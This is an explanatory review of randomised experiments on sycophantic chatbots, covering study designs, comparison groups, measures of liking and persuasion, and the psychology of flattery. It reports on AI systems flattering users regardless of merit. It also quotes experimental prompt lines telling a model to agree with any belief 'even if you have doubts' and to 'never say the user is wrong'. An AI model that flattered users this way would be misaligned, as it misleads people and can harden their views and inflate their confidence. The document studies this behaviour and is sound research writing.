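# Flattering, disagreeable and neutral chatbots: randomised experiments on what users like and what persuades them

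## What the experiments compare and what they measure

Chatbot sycophancy is the tendency of conversational AI systems to agree with users, praise them or approve of their actions, whether or not this is deserved. These chatbots run on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which generate text in response to text. People now use them to discuss political opinions, family quarrels and money decisions. Since 2025, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on the effects of sycophancy. They randomly assign some people to a chatbot that flatters them and others to one that contradicts them or takes no side. They then measure how much people liked the conversation and how far it changed their opinions, certainty or choices.

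*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot drew people's decisions away from their first inclination, even though it mostly agreed with them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested chatbots that behaved differently, measured different outcomes and used different comparison groups.

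### The basic experiment

The first experiment by Rathje and colleagues followed the usual procedure, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. 1,083 people in the United States rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. They then had a short discussion with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave the same ratings again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4o: the default model, one instructed to validate the participant's perspective, one instructed to question it, or one that chatted about cats and dogs. Researchers create such versions with a system prompt, which is text that the model processes before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

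Other studies change parts of this design. Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of opinions. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten tasks from a pool of thirty, such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes or skipped the chat, and then made their decision. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how willing people were to repair a conflict after discussing it with a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) extended the exposure to twelve conversations over three weeks.

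Random assignment allows the researchers to identify causes. In a survey of people who already use flattering or blunt chatbots, any difference in opinion between the two groups could have existed before they used the chatbots. Ratings also vary with how often people use AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's sample, people who used AI tools at least weekly enjoyed the conversations about half a standard deviation more than people who used them less. Random assignment spreads frequent users, stubborn people and lonely people roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what the researchers varied.

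Comparing each person's ratings before and after a chat doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot's stance, because some people change position even when the chatbot argues both sides. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Of those whose chatbot always opposed them, 59% changed their stated position, but so did 31% of those whose chatbot gave arguments for both sides.

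Most of these teams also preregister their experiments, which means they file a dated record of their hypotheses, exclusion rules and main analyses before they see the data. The plan for *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), for example, excluded anyone who switched browser tabs more than twice during the chat. Choosing the main analyses in advance matters because a single chat study can easily produce twenty outcomes per person. If the chatbots had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, testing all twenty at the usual 5% threshold would still give a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see what changed. Ibrahim and colleagues list their changes. In one model, they left out a baseline question because it asked about chatbots in general, while the later questions asked about the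 participant's own chatbot. They reached the same conclusion when they included it.

A manipulation check tests whether participants encountered, or noticed, the behaviour the researchers intended the chatbot to show. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran their chatbots through published test sets before any participant saw them. Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model rate the transcripts and compared a subset of its ratings with human ones. Ibrahim and colleagues did both kinds of check and also asked participants how much validation and how much challenge they had received.

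Checking whether participants recognised the chatbot's stance can change how a result is interpreted. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot a party identity as well as a position on an issue. People who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the opposing party ended with a smaller gap in warmth between the two parties than people who talked to an agreeing one from their own. The effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues kept only the participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that their instruction to stay civil partly explains this. However, people who read the chatbot correctly may differ from those who misread it, so the groups that remain are no longer strictly random.

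### Instructions to flatter and instructions to disagree

Here, a flattering chatbot is one instructed to agree with, validate or praise the user regardless of the merits. Validating means telling users that their view, feeling or action is reasonable or right. Naveed and Fain print their full instructions for two strengths of flattery. In the stronger version, the model must take any belief the user states and "agree with it and reinforce it, even if you have doubts". The instructions also include the line "Never say the user is wrong." In the milder version, the model may raise a concern if it does so gently and affirms the user first.

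Conlon and Schwardmann asked for much less flattery. Their flattering chatbot had the same prompt as their ordinary one, plus encouragement to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Song and colleagues scripted the agreement, with replies like "I completely agree with you, because...". Chatbots described as flattering therefore differ widely in how much they flatter, and a weak effect in one experiment may only mean that the flattery was weak.

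A disagreeable, or challenging, chatbot is instructed to question the user's view and offer counterarguments, but it need not be rude. The version in Song and colleagues' experiment used the formula "I understand, but I disagree, because...". Ibrahim and colleagues made their chatbot challenging by inserting an invented exchange into the hidden part of the conversation, in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. They gave all their chatbots identical instructions on tone and style. If the tone had also varied, it would be unclear whether participants objected to the disagreement or to the way it was expressed.

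### Five comparison groups

To test whether a flattering chatbot is better liked or more persuasive, researchers have compared it with five different alternatives. They have treated each of the five as "neutral" at some point.

The **default assistant** is a commercial model with no instruction about agreeing or disagreeing. It is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if companies made their current products more flattering. It is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that doesn't flatter, since 62% of the considerations it raised in Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts favoured the participant's initial leaning. The default also changes with every model release, so experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have different baselines even if neither team added instructions.

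An **even-handed chatbot** presents several perspectives without siding with or against the user. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to isolate the effects of affirming people, since challenging them may have effects of its own. They had the model draft a reply without any instruction about stance, then made a second call to a language model to remove any remaining validating language. Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot instead gave one argument for the participant's view and one against. This is still an intervention, because everyone in the group receives a counterargument they might not have thought of.

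Naveed and Fain's **accuracy-first chatbot** had a prompt that began with the goal of "accuracy and clear thinking, not agreement or validation". The experiment tests how much approval an assistant loses when its designers put being right ahead of being agreeable. How often the chatbot disagrees depends on what the participant says, because it should agree with sound claims. The prompt also asked for brevity and little praise, and Naveed and Fain concede that they cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the chatbot's manner.

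In an **off-topic control**, people talk to a chatbot about something unrelated to the attitude under study, most often pets. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* used the same model, interface and politeness rules for a debate on cats and dogs as for its political conversation. This holds constant the novelty of talking to a machine, the time spent and the experience of answering the same questions twice, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing the topic itself. The control works less well for measuring how much people like a chatbot, because they may enjoy a chat about dogs more than one about abortion however the chatbot behaves.

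Finally, a **no-conversation control** group answers the same questions without talking to a chatbot. Only this group shows how people would have decided without AI, which is what most public worry about flattery concerns. Its members can't provide ratings of liking because they have no chatbot to rate. Comparing them with chatbot users measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the extra time to think. Conlon and Schwardmann examined whether thinking time might explain the effects and found no larger effects in tasks where people deliberated longer.

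Their experiment also shows how much the choice of comparison group matters, because it included three of the groups. They measured the polarisation of choices, which is the gap between the average decisions of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Compared with no conversation, the default assistant narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more flattering chatbot narrowed it by 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same data would therefore support the conclusion that flattery polarises people if the flattering chatbot were compared only with the default assistant, and that flattery has no effect on polarisation if it were compared only with no conversation.

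Comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one, with no third group, is the least informative design. For example, people might rate their trust in the flattering chatbot at 5 on a seven-point scale and in the critical one at 4. If a neutral chatbot would have scored 4, flattery raised trust by a point, but if it would have scored 5, flattery had no effect and criticism lowered trust by a point. A score in between would mean that both had an effect, and no statistical analysis can recover the missing score. Conlon and Schwardmann make a related objection to Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which is that comparing a flattering chatbot with an anti-flattering one does not show the effect of either relative to having no AI.

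Naveed and Fain's ratings show how comparing a flattering chatbot only with its opposite can mislead. On a five-point scale of how respectfully the AI had treated their view, participants gave the strongly flattering chatbot an average of 4.47 and the accuracy-first one 3.66. The default assistant did not differ significantly from the flattering one, which suggests a penalty for the accuracy-first chatbot. Without the default assistant, the difference would look like a reward for flattery. Comparing only the two opposites is still useful to someone who has to choose between them, and it gives a small sample its best chance of detecting any difference.

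### Measures of liking

Most experiments ask for ratings straight after the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how enjoyable and useful it was. Naveed and Fain had participants agree or disagree with statements such as "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully" and "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation". These are different judgements. For example, a person can find a chatbot useful without enjoying the conversation.

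Trust is the hardest of these outcomes to compare because the studies measure it differently. Naveed and Fain asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information and reasoning. Song and colleagues averaged several items about whether the advice seemed credible and whether it seemed objective, with "no hidden agenda". People could rate a chatbot that opposes everything they say as less objective but still find its arguments sound. Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias as a separate outcome.

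Asking whether people want to use a chatbot again comes closer to measuring behaviour. Cheng and colleagues measured the desire to keep using the model. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, and for a randomly selected 1% of them, one such answer could determine which chatbot they got. People who know that an answer may count have a reason to think about it.

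In one of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had each participant try three unlabelled chatbots and then choose one to continue with. Such choices can differ from ratings, because people who have just tried three chatbots can compare them directly, while people who have tried only one judge it against their expectations. A choice also does not show how strong the preference is.

### Measures of persuasion

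The simplest measure is signed attitude change, the rating after the conversation minus the rating before. On a scale of support for a policy, a positive number means a move towards support and a negative number means a move towards opposition. A group average can mislead, because when supporters and opponents both harden their views, the changes cancel out. Naveed and Fain found a negative average for their accuracy-first chatbot relative to the default. They caution that this means movement towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion, not necessarily away from people's original views.

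Attitude extremity is the distance of a rating from the midpoint of its scale, in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 100, it equals |rating − 50|. The following table shows four invented people who rate their support for a policy before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Anna and Ben talk to a flattering chatbot, while Carla and David talk to a disagreeable one that argues against the policy.

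| Person | Before | After | Signed change | Extremity before | Extremity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 73 | +3 | 20 | 23 |
| Ben | 30 | 27 | −3 | 20 | 23 |
| Carla | 70 | 66 | −4 | 20 | 16 |
| David | 55 | 42 | −13 | 5 | 8 |

Anna and Ben's average rating is 50 both before and after, so the average signed change is zero and does not show that each has become 3 points more extreme. An increase of this size is realistic, since Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points among people who talked to Rathje and colleagues' flattering chatbot.

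The extremity score is misleading for Carla and David. The disagreeable chatbot moved Carla 4 points towards its side, and her extremity fell from 20 to 16. It moved David 13 points, which took him across the midpoint, and his extremity rose from 5 to 8. On average the two moved 8.5 points towards the chatbot's side, but their extremity fell by only half a point. A reader who saw only the change in extremity might conclude that argument hardly works. Extremity is a poor measure of persuasion among people near the middle, though it measures entrenchment well among people who stay on their own side.

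David's change counts differently in polarisation of choices, which depends on where people started. This measure is the average choice of those who first leaned up minus the average choice of those who first leaned down. In Conlon and Schwardmann's no-conversation group, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The default assistant lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103, so polarisation changed by −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216, leaving a gap of about 0.81. David began just above the middle and ended below it, so he would narrow the gap even though his extremity grew.

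Song and colleagues scored persuasion more coarsely, by whether a person switched between supporting the statement, opposing it and having no clear position. By this measure, David would count as persuaded but Carla would not. Someone who went from agreement to "not sure" would count as much as someone who reversed completely.

Certainty is how sure people say they are of their own view. It can rise when attitudes don't change, and even when people move away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their default assistant moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings and also made them 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well. They interpret the added certainty as a sign that people found the advice informative. Greater certainty is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment unless extremity or polarisation also rises.

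The rating scales run to 5, 7 or 100 points, so researchers often convert differences into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary around the mean. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, and above 79% when d is 0.8.

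The size of d depends on which standard deviation is used. For outcomes measured once, Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of individual ratings within the groups. For outcomes measured repeatedly over weeks, they divide by the standard deviation of participants' averages. Averages vary less than single ratings, so the same raw difference gives a larger d. Conlon and Schwardmann use the standard deviation of choices in their no-conversation group, calculated separately for each task. An effect of 0.2 in one experiment is therefore only roughly comparable to an effect of 0.2 in another.

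## Why people like praise and dislike contradiction: theory and earlier experiments

The American social psychologist Edward Jones set out the study of flattery in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, a term for the tactics people use to make a particular person like them, usually for some gain. Appelbaum and Hughes (1998), in *Ingratiation as a political tactic*, list four such tactics: praising the other person, doing favours, agreeing with the other person's opinions and presenting oneself well. Researchers often put praise and agreement into one set of instructions for a flattering chatbot, although a chatbot can do one without the other. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everything would agree with a user who wrote "I handled that badly", which would be criticism rather than praise.

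Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Ingratiation, such as praising one's boss, had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic and how transparent it seemed. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, flattery should raise ratings of enjoyment more than ratings of accuracy.

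Flattery tends to work better on the person who receives it than on people who watch. The psychologist Roos Vonk, who published experiments on this in 2002, attributed this to vanity, because recipients want to believe the compliment and onlookers have no such motive. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, suggest that onlookers also compare themselves with the person who received the compliment. This makes their spontaneous reaction less favourable, even though they may consciously approve of a compliment that seems sincere. In a chatbot experiment, every participant is a recipient and the researchers who later read the transcripts are onlookers, so an exchange that looks fawning to the researchers may have seemed reasonable to the participant.

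### Liking those who agree

Donn Byrne, another American psychologist, separated agreement from praise in experiments he began publishing in 1961. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes and later read one that a stranger had supposedly completed. Byrne had forged the answers to match the participant's on some topics and not on others. The larger the share that matched, the more participants liked the stranger. Byrne argued that agreement is rewarding because it suggests to people that they understand the world correctly. The forged answers did not compliment the participant, so users might like a chatbot more simply because it agrees with them.

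In 1986 Milton Rosenbaum argued that Byrne had misinterpreted his own effect, and that it arose because disagreement repels people, while agreement adds little. Rosenbaum added a group that learned nothing about the stranger's attitudes. Participants liked an agreeing stranger no more than one whose attitudes they didn't know, but they liked a disagreeing stranger less. Byrne and his colleagues replied that people assume strangers share their views until they learn otherwise, so the unknown stranger was not a neutral comparison. A default assistant may be a poor baseline for the same reason, if users expect it to agree with them.

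People also tend to prefer computers that resemble them, as Johnson and Gardner (2005) note in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*. Chiasson (2004) describes an experiment with two text programs, a dominant one that made confident assertions and a submissive one that made suggestions. Participants preferred the program whose personality matched their own and found it more helpful. But this experiment tested similarity of manner, and people might care less whether a program shares their opinions.

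### Feeling good and feeling understood

According to self-enhancement theory, people welcome praise because they want to think well of themselves. Self-verification theory, which William Swann developed in the 1980s, adds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because stable self-views make the world predictable. For people with a high opinion of themselves, praise satisfies both wishes. People with a low opinion of themselves should welcome praise if self-enhancement is the stronger motive, but prefer criticism that fits their self-image if self-verification is stronger.

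Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, separated the two motives by pooling studies that measured how participants already saw themselves and then compared their reactions to positive and negative feedback. A general preference for positive feedback counts as self-enhancement, and a weaker or reversed preference among people with negative self-views counts as self-verification. The pooled studies showed both. According to the summary in Seih et al. (2013), people with a low opinion of themselves felt better after praise, as self-enhancement predicts, but when they judged how accurate the feedback was, they leaned towards whatever matched their self-view, as self-verification predicts.

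Some reviewers had treated a single 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides as proof that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. Kwang and Swann object that only one of its six studies measured people's existing self-views. In that study the two effects were almost equal, with correlations of 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification.

The split between feelings and judgements matters here because chatbot experiments measure both. Almost everyone should enjoy a flattering chatbot more, but it should gain trust mainly among people who already think well of themselves. Even they may welcome very strong praise less. Kwang and Swann cite a study of married couples in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them extremely favourably.

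They also found that people stop seeking criticism when it might mean rejection, and prefer evaluations that fit their self-view when a relationship is secure. A chatbot can't leave its user, so people with a low opinion of themselves might accept criticism from it fairly readily, but this extends the theory well beyond the human relationships it was based on. Applying the theory to gun control is also a stretch, because it concerns people's views of themselves. Doing so requires assuming that people take agreement with their opinion as a compliment to their judgement.

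### Resistance to pressure

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance explains why pressure can backfire. People believe they are free to hold certain opinions and make certain choices. When someone threatens one of these freedoms, they feel an urge to restore it. They may cling to the threatened opinion, move further away from the opinion being urged on them, or think worse of the person urging it. The urge to restore a freedom grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. A chatbot that orders a user to abandon a lifelong conviction should therefore provoke more resistance than one that politely offers a counterargument on a question the user has hardly considered.

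Kindness can provoke resistance as well. In an experiment that Brehm and Ann Cole published in 1966, participants had to give their impressions of a stranger, who brought some of them a soft drink they had not asked for. When participants thought their impressions mattered, those who had received the drink were less likely to help the stranger with a chore. Praise could also provoke resistance if users recognise it as an attempt to win them over.

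### Predictions for the three kinds of chatbot

None of these theorists wrote about language models, so the predictions in the table apply their reasoning to a new case.

| Theory | Flattering chatbot | Even-handed chatbot | Disagreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | People like it more, but think it only slightly more competent | Gains nothing from praise or agreement | Gains nothing from praise or agreement |
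| Similarity and attraction | People like it most (Byrne), or no more than a neutral one (Rosenbaum) | Liking falls in between, or equals that of the flattering chatbot | People like it least |
| Self-enhancement | Almost everyone feels better | Little change in mood | Almost everyone feels worse |
| Self-verification | People with a low opinion of themselves doubt its praise | They may find it more credible than praise | They may find its criticism accurate |
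| Reactance | Little resistance, unless the praise feels like pressure | Little resistance | People resist, and their view may harden |

Byrne's and Rosenbaum's theories imply different ratings for the neutral chatbot. If agreement attracts people, as Byrne argued, they should rate it below the flattering chatbot. If disagreement repels people but agreement doesn't attract them, as Rosenbaum argued, they should rate the neutral and flattering chatbots similarly and only the disagreeable one lower.

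Reactance is the only theory here that directly predicts how a disagreeable chatbot will affect the opinion it attacks. The others explain why people would dislike such a chatbot, but someone can dislike a chatbot and still accept its argument. Song and colleagues' participants switched position more often when the chatbot always opposed them than when it argued both sides. Strong reactance would have made them switch less often. Reactance may still explain the poor ratings of disagreeable chatbots, even if it rarely hardens opinions.

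### Fogg and Nass's flattering computer

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University tested whether people apply to computers the social rules they follow with one another. They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and repeated the experiment, a method described in *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996). Reeves and Nass held that people respond automatically to anything that behaves socially, even when they know it is a machine.

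In one of their experiments, 22 people took a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably on 20 of 22 adjectives than those who answered on a different one across the room. All of them denied that they had changed their answers out of politeness. Researchers who ask users to rate a chatbot in its own chat window could get inflated scores for the same reason.

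*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) used this method to study flattery. Its 41 participants, all undergraduates who knew how to use computers, played twelve rounds of a guessing game, which Chiasson describes in detail. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before guessing, usually wrongly. It then asked the participant to suggest a question that would help it identify that animal next time. The computer gave feedback after each suggestion, then started the next round.

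One of the three groups received what Fogg and Nass call sincere praise, which supposedly reflected the quality of the participants' suggestions. The second received flattery, which participants knew did not depend on anything they had typed. The third received generic feedback. Compared with the generic group, the flattered participants reported better moods, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Participants who received sincere praise responded much like those who were flattered, so knowing that the praise was baseless made no apparent difference.

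With about 14 people in each group, a difference between two groups had to reach a Cohen's d of nearly 0.8 to be significant on the usual two-sided test. The measured effects of flattery were therefore probably large, though small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The finding that sincere praise and flattery had similar effects is less certain, because an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

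In Chiasson's summary of the Stanford flattery research, people dismissed a computer's criticism when they knew it was random, but when they thought they deserved it, they felt worse about both themselves and the computer. This suggests that once users notice a chatbot disagrees whatever they say, they have a reason to ignore its objections. Praise, by contrast, seems to keep its effect even when users know it is automatic.

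Later experiments had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner report that in an earlier study they ran with Janet Wiles, flattery worked only on people with a lot of computer experience. Those people tended to believe the computer, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. In *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery in Games* (2015), a computer voice praised half of the 42 players during a video game. The praised players scored lower than the others and rated the game no differently.

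In *Criticism or Praise?*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) found that people who received written criticism from a computer reported more motivation, remembered more and thought the computer was more intelligent. People could likewise enjoy a disagreeable chatbot less but think it more intelligent.

### Flattery that people see through

Fogg and Nass's computer had nothing to sell, but Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants read a new department store's advertisement praising their sense of style, and most recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes. In one of the studies, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Chan and Sengupta worked, 55 students gave their instant and considered reactions, then reported their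 attitudes and purchasing intentions again three days later.

The instant reactions were more favourable than the considered ones and better predicted whether people said they would shop at the store or join its club. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes this as a subtle influence that remains after people have consciously corrected for the flattery. But people might warm to any new shop at first glance, so to test whether flattery caused the reaction, Chan and Sengupta asked some participants to write about something they wanted to change in themselves and others to write about a trait they valued. Flattery had a larger effect on the instant reactions of people who had just criticised themselves than on those of people who had just affirmed themselves.

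This result fits self-enhancement, because people whose self-esteem had been lowered were more receptive to praise. It does not refute self-verification, which concerns firmly held self-views. Someone who has spent a few minutes writing about a fault may still have a high opinion of themselves.

Most chatbot experiments collect considered ratings, as Chan and Sengupta's explicit measure did. Participants who notice that a chatbot is flattering them may rate it lower but still feel drawn to use it again, which is another reason why people's choices of chatbot can differ from their ratings.

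### Praise without arguments

In the guessing game and advertisement experiments, researchers measured people's attitudes towards the flatterer (the computer or the store) but not their opinions on a separate subject, so liking and persuasion were largely the same outcome. By contrast, a chatbot that discusses gun control can change how people feel about the chatbot without changing their views on gun control, or the other way round.

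The praise also contained no arguments. "Great suggestion" gives a player no new information about animals, and a compliment on someone's style is no reason to think a shop is good. A flattering chatbot in a political conversation usually gives reasons as well as approval, and some of them may be new to the user. If the user's opinion then becomes more extreme, either the approval or the reasons could be responsible. Similarly, a disagreeable chatbot's counterarguments may persuade people while its opposition provokes them. Experiments with scripted compliments cannot show which influence is stronger, because the compliments contain nothing that could persuade anyone about a separate topic.

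## Political conversations with agreeing, opposing and neutral chatbots

Unlike players of Fogg and Nass's guessing game, people in a political conversation usually have an opinion that the chatbot could change. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on such conversations, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. In the first two, Rathje and colleagues compared flattering, disagreeable and default chatbots with an off-topic control. In the third, they varied whether the chatbots supplied facts.

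Rathje and colleagues posted version 1 of the paper in September 2025 on PsyArXiv, a site where psychologists share work before peer review. It had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026. Naveed and Fain cite version 1 in their 2026 paper.

### Two experiments on four issues

For the first experiment, on gun control, the researchers recruited the 1,083 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They instructed the disagreeable chatbot to question people's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, which is milder than "disagreeable" suggests. If the participants were split equally, each of the four groups had about 270 people.

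The second experiment had 1,019 participants and the same four groups, but it used the newer GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. It therefore tested whether the first result depended on gun control or on GPT-4o, which many users considered unusually warm. The researchers also added a measure of how much people engaged with the AI.

The flattering chatbot agreed with each user's view on gun control and the disagreeable one opposed it, so neither had a fixed political position. Hedrih notes that the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced. In a mostly Democratic sample, the flattering chatbot would mainly have defended gun control and the disagreeable one would mainly have attacked it. A difference between the chatbot groups could then have arisen because one side had better arguments.

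### Enjoyment and choice

Participants preferred the flattering chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them more often. According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, people who talked to a disagreeable chatbot were also less inclined to use it again.

Byrne's and Rosenbaum's theories both predict that the flattering chatbot will be more popular than the disagreeable one, so this preference does not show which theory is right. Ratings of a chatbot in between would help. Futurism describes lower enjoyment as the main effect of making the chatbot disagreeable, which fits Rosenbaum's view that disagreement repels people. But if enjoyment was lower only than in the off-topic control, the political topic could be partly responsible, so the default assistant would be a better comparison.

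The result on which chatbot people chose has a similar limitation. Someone who picks a flattering chatbot over a disagreeable one might have picked an ordinary assistant over both. The result shows that companies would probably lose users if they replaced a flattering product with one that challenged people, but it doesn't show that they would gain users by making an ordinary product more flattering.

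### Why the opposing chatbot seemed biased

Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. But the researchers had told both kinds which side to take, for or against the participant, so participants noticed the slant in the disagreeable chatbots and missed it in the flattering ones.

One explanation is naive realism, the tendency to experience one's own opinion as a plain reading of the facts. Sources that share the opinion then seem accurate, while those that reject it seem to distort the facts. In a well-known demonstration published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its side.

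But people could reach the same verdict by reasoning sensibly from what they already believe. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that gun control reduces murders, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be careful or slanted. A careful chatbot gives the correct answer 90% of the time, while a slanted one is equally likely to support either side. The probability that a careful chatbot agrees with her is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a slanted one. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is careful is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. She has good reason to trust the agreeing chatbot more, even if she doesn't want to be flattered. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro made a similar argument about newspapers in 2006.

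Her reasoning goes wrong because the flattering chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she believed, and she cannot tell this from a single conversation. Researchers could show participants a second transcript in which the same chatbot agreed just as warmly with someone who held the opposite view. If participants still called the chatbot unbiased, wishful thinking would be a better explanation than sensible reasoning from limited information.

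People do not always think a less agreeable chatbot is biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants judged flattering and non-flattering AI to be equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the flattery was hard to spot because the AI seldom told users outright that they were right, and instead affirmed them indirectly in neutral, academic language. In both sets of experiments people failed to see flattery as bias, but they judged the less agreeable chatbot differently. This may be because political arguments have two familiar sides, so a chatbot that questions someone's view on abortion can look like an opponent in a way that one giving advice about a quarrel with a sister does not.

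### How far the flattering chatbot moved people

Iyer reports that the flattering chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points. The change in extremity is small. On a scale from 0 to 100, it would move someone's support for gun control from 75 to just under 78.

An average of 2.68 points could come from nearly everyone moving a little, or from one person in ten moving about 27 points and the rest not moving. The second would be more worrying because a short conversation would have transformed some people's views. The average also leaves out people who had no room to move, such as someone who already rated gun control at 100 and so could not become more extreme on the scale.

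The researchers took the second ratings straight after a short conversation, so these figures don't show how long the effect lasted or how large it would be with frequent use. Ten conversations could have less than ten times the effect of one if people hear the same arguments again, or more if they start to seek out the chatbot whenever they want support.

Some of the shift may also come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. Someone who has just discussed gun control with a very supportive chatbot, and then sees the same gun control question again, can probably guess that the chatbot was supposed to change their answer. The cats and dogs group also saw the same questions twice, but had less reason to suspect this.

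### Whether the disagreeable chatbot softened views

Accounts of the disagreeable chatbot's effect conflict. According to the abstract of version 1, which does not name the comparison group, disagreeable chatbots decreased extremity and certainty. Iyer quotes a "2.28-point decrease in extremity compared to the control condition". But Futurism reports that disagreeable chatbots lowered neither extremity nor certainty compared with the control group.

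Iyer's figure is the better evidence for the first experiment because it comes from a direct quotation and includes a comparison group. Futurism summarises all three experiments together, and its statement could be true of the later ones. It may also describe a different version of the paper, because it quotes the researchers as warning of echo chambers that "increase polarization", while the wording in the abstract of version 1 is "attitude extremity and overconfidence". The claim that disagreement made people less extreme than a chat about pets did is reasonably well supported for gun control. It is unsettled for abortion, immigration and healthcare, because none of these accounts gives a separate figure for the second experiment.

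An effect of this size could easily be significant in one analysis and not in another. With 270 people in each group, whether a difference of 2.28 points is significant depends on how much individual changes vary. The difference is significant if those changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points, but not if the standard deviation is 15 points, which gives a margin of about 2.5. Small differences in how researchers exclude participants or adjust for their first ratings could also affect whether the difference is significant.

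The flattering and disagreeable groups differed in extremity whether or not the disagreeable chatbot had an effect. If both of Iyer's figures are relative to the control group, the groups ended about 5 points apart. If the disagreeable chatbot had no effect, the gap was closer to 2.7 points. The difference between the groups is therefore better supported than the claim that each chatbot had its own effect.

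Even if the results showed no effect on extremity, the disagreeable chatbot could still have persuaded people, because those it moved past the midpoint of the scale could count as more extreme. A better measure would be how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for.

Neither Iyer nor Futurism reports that the disagreeable chatbot made views more extreme on average, as strong reactance would have done. Participants found it less enjoyable and thought it highly biased, but on Iyer's figures they still moved somewhat towards its position.

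### The default assistant

Rathje and colleagues expected the uninstructed GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme, but it had no significant effect on extremity. Iyer takes this as a sign that the model did not behave like a flattering chatbot in the experiment. This is plausible because a commercial model may present both sides of a political question unless the user asks it not to.

The null result doesn't rule out a weaker form of flattery, though. Suppose the default assistant had half the effect of the flattering one, or 1.34 points. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 270 people per group would detect that effect only about one time in three, so Rathje and colleagues could easily have missed it.

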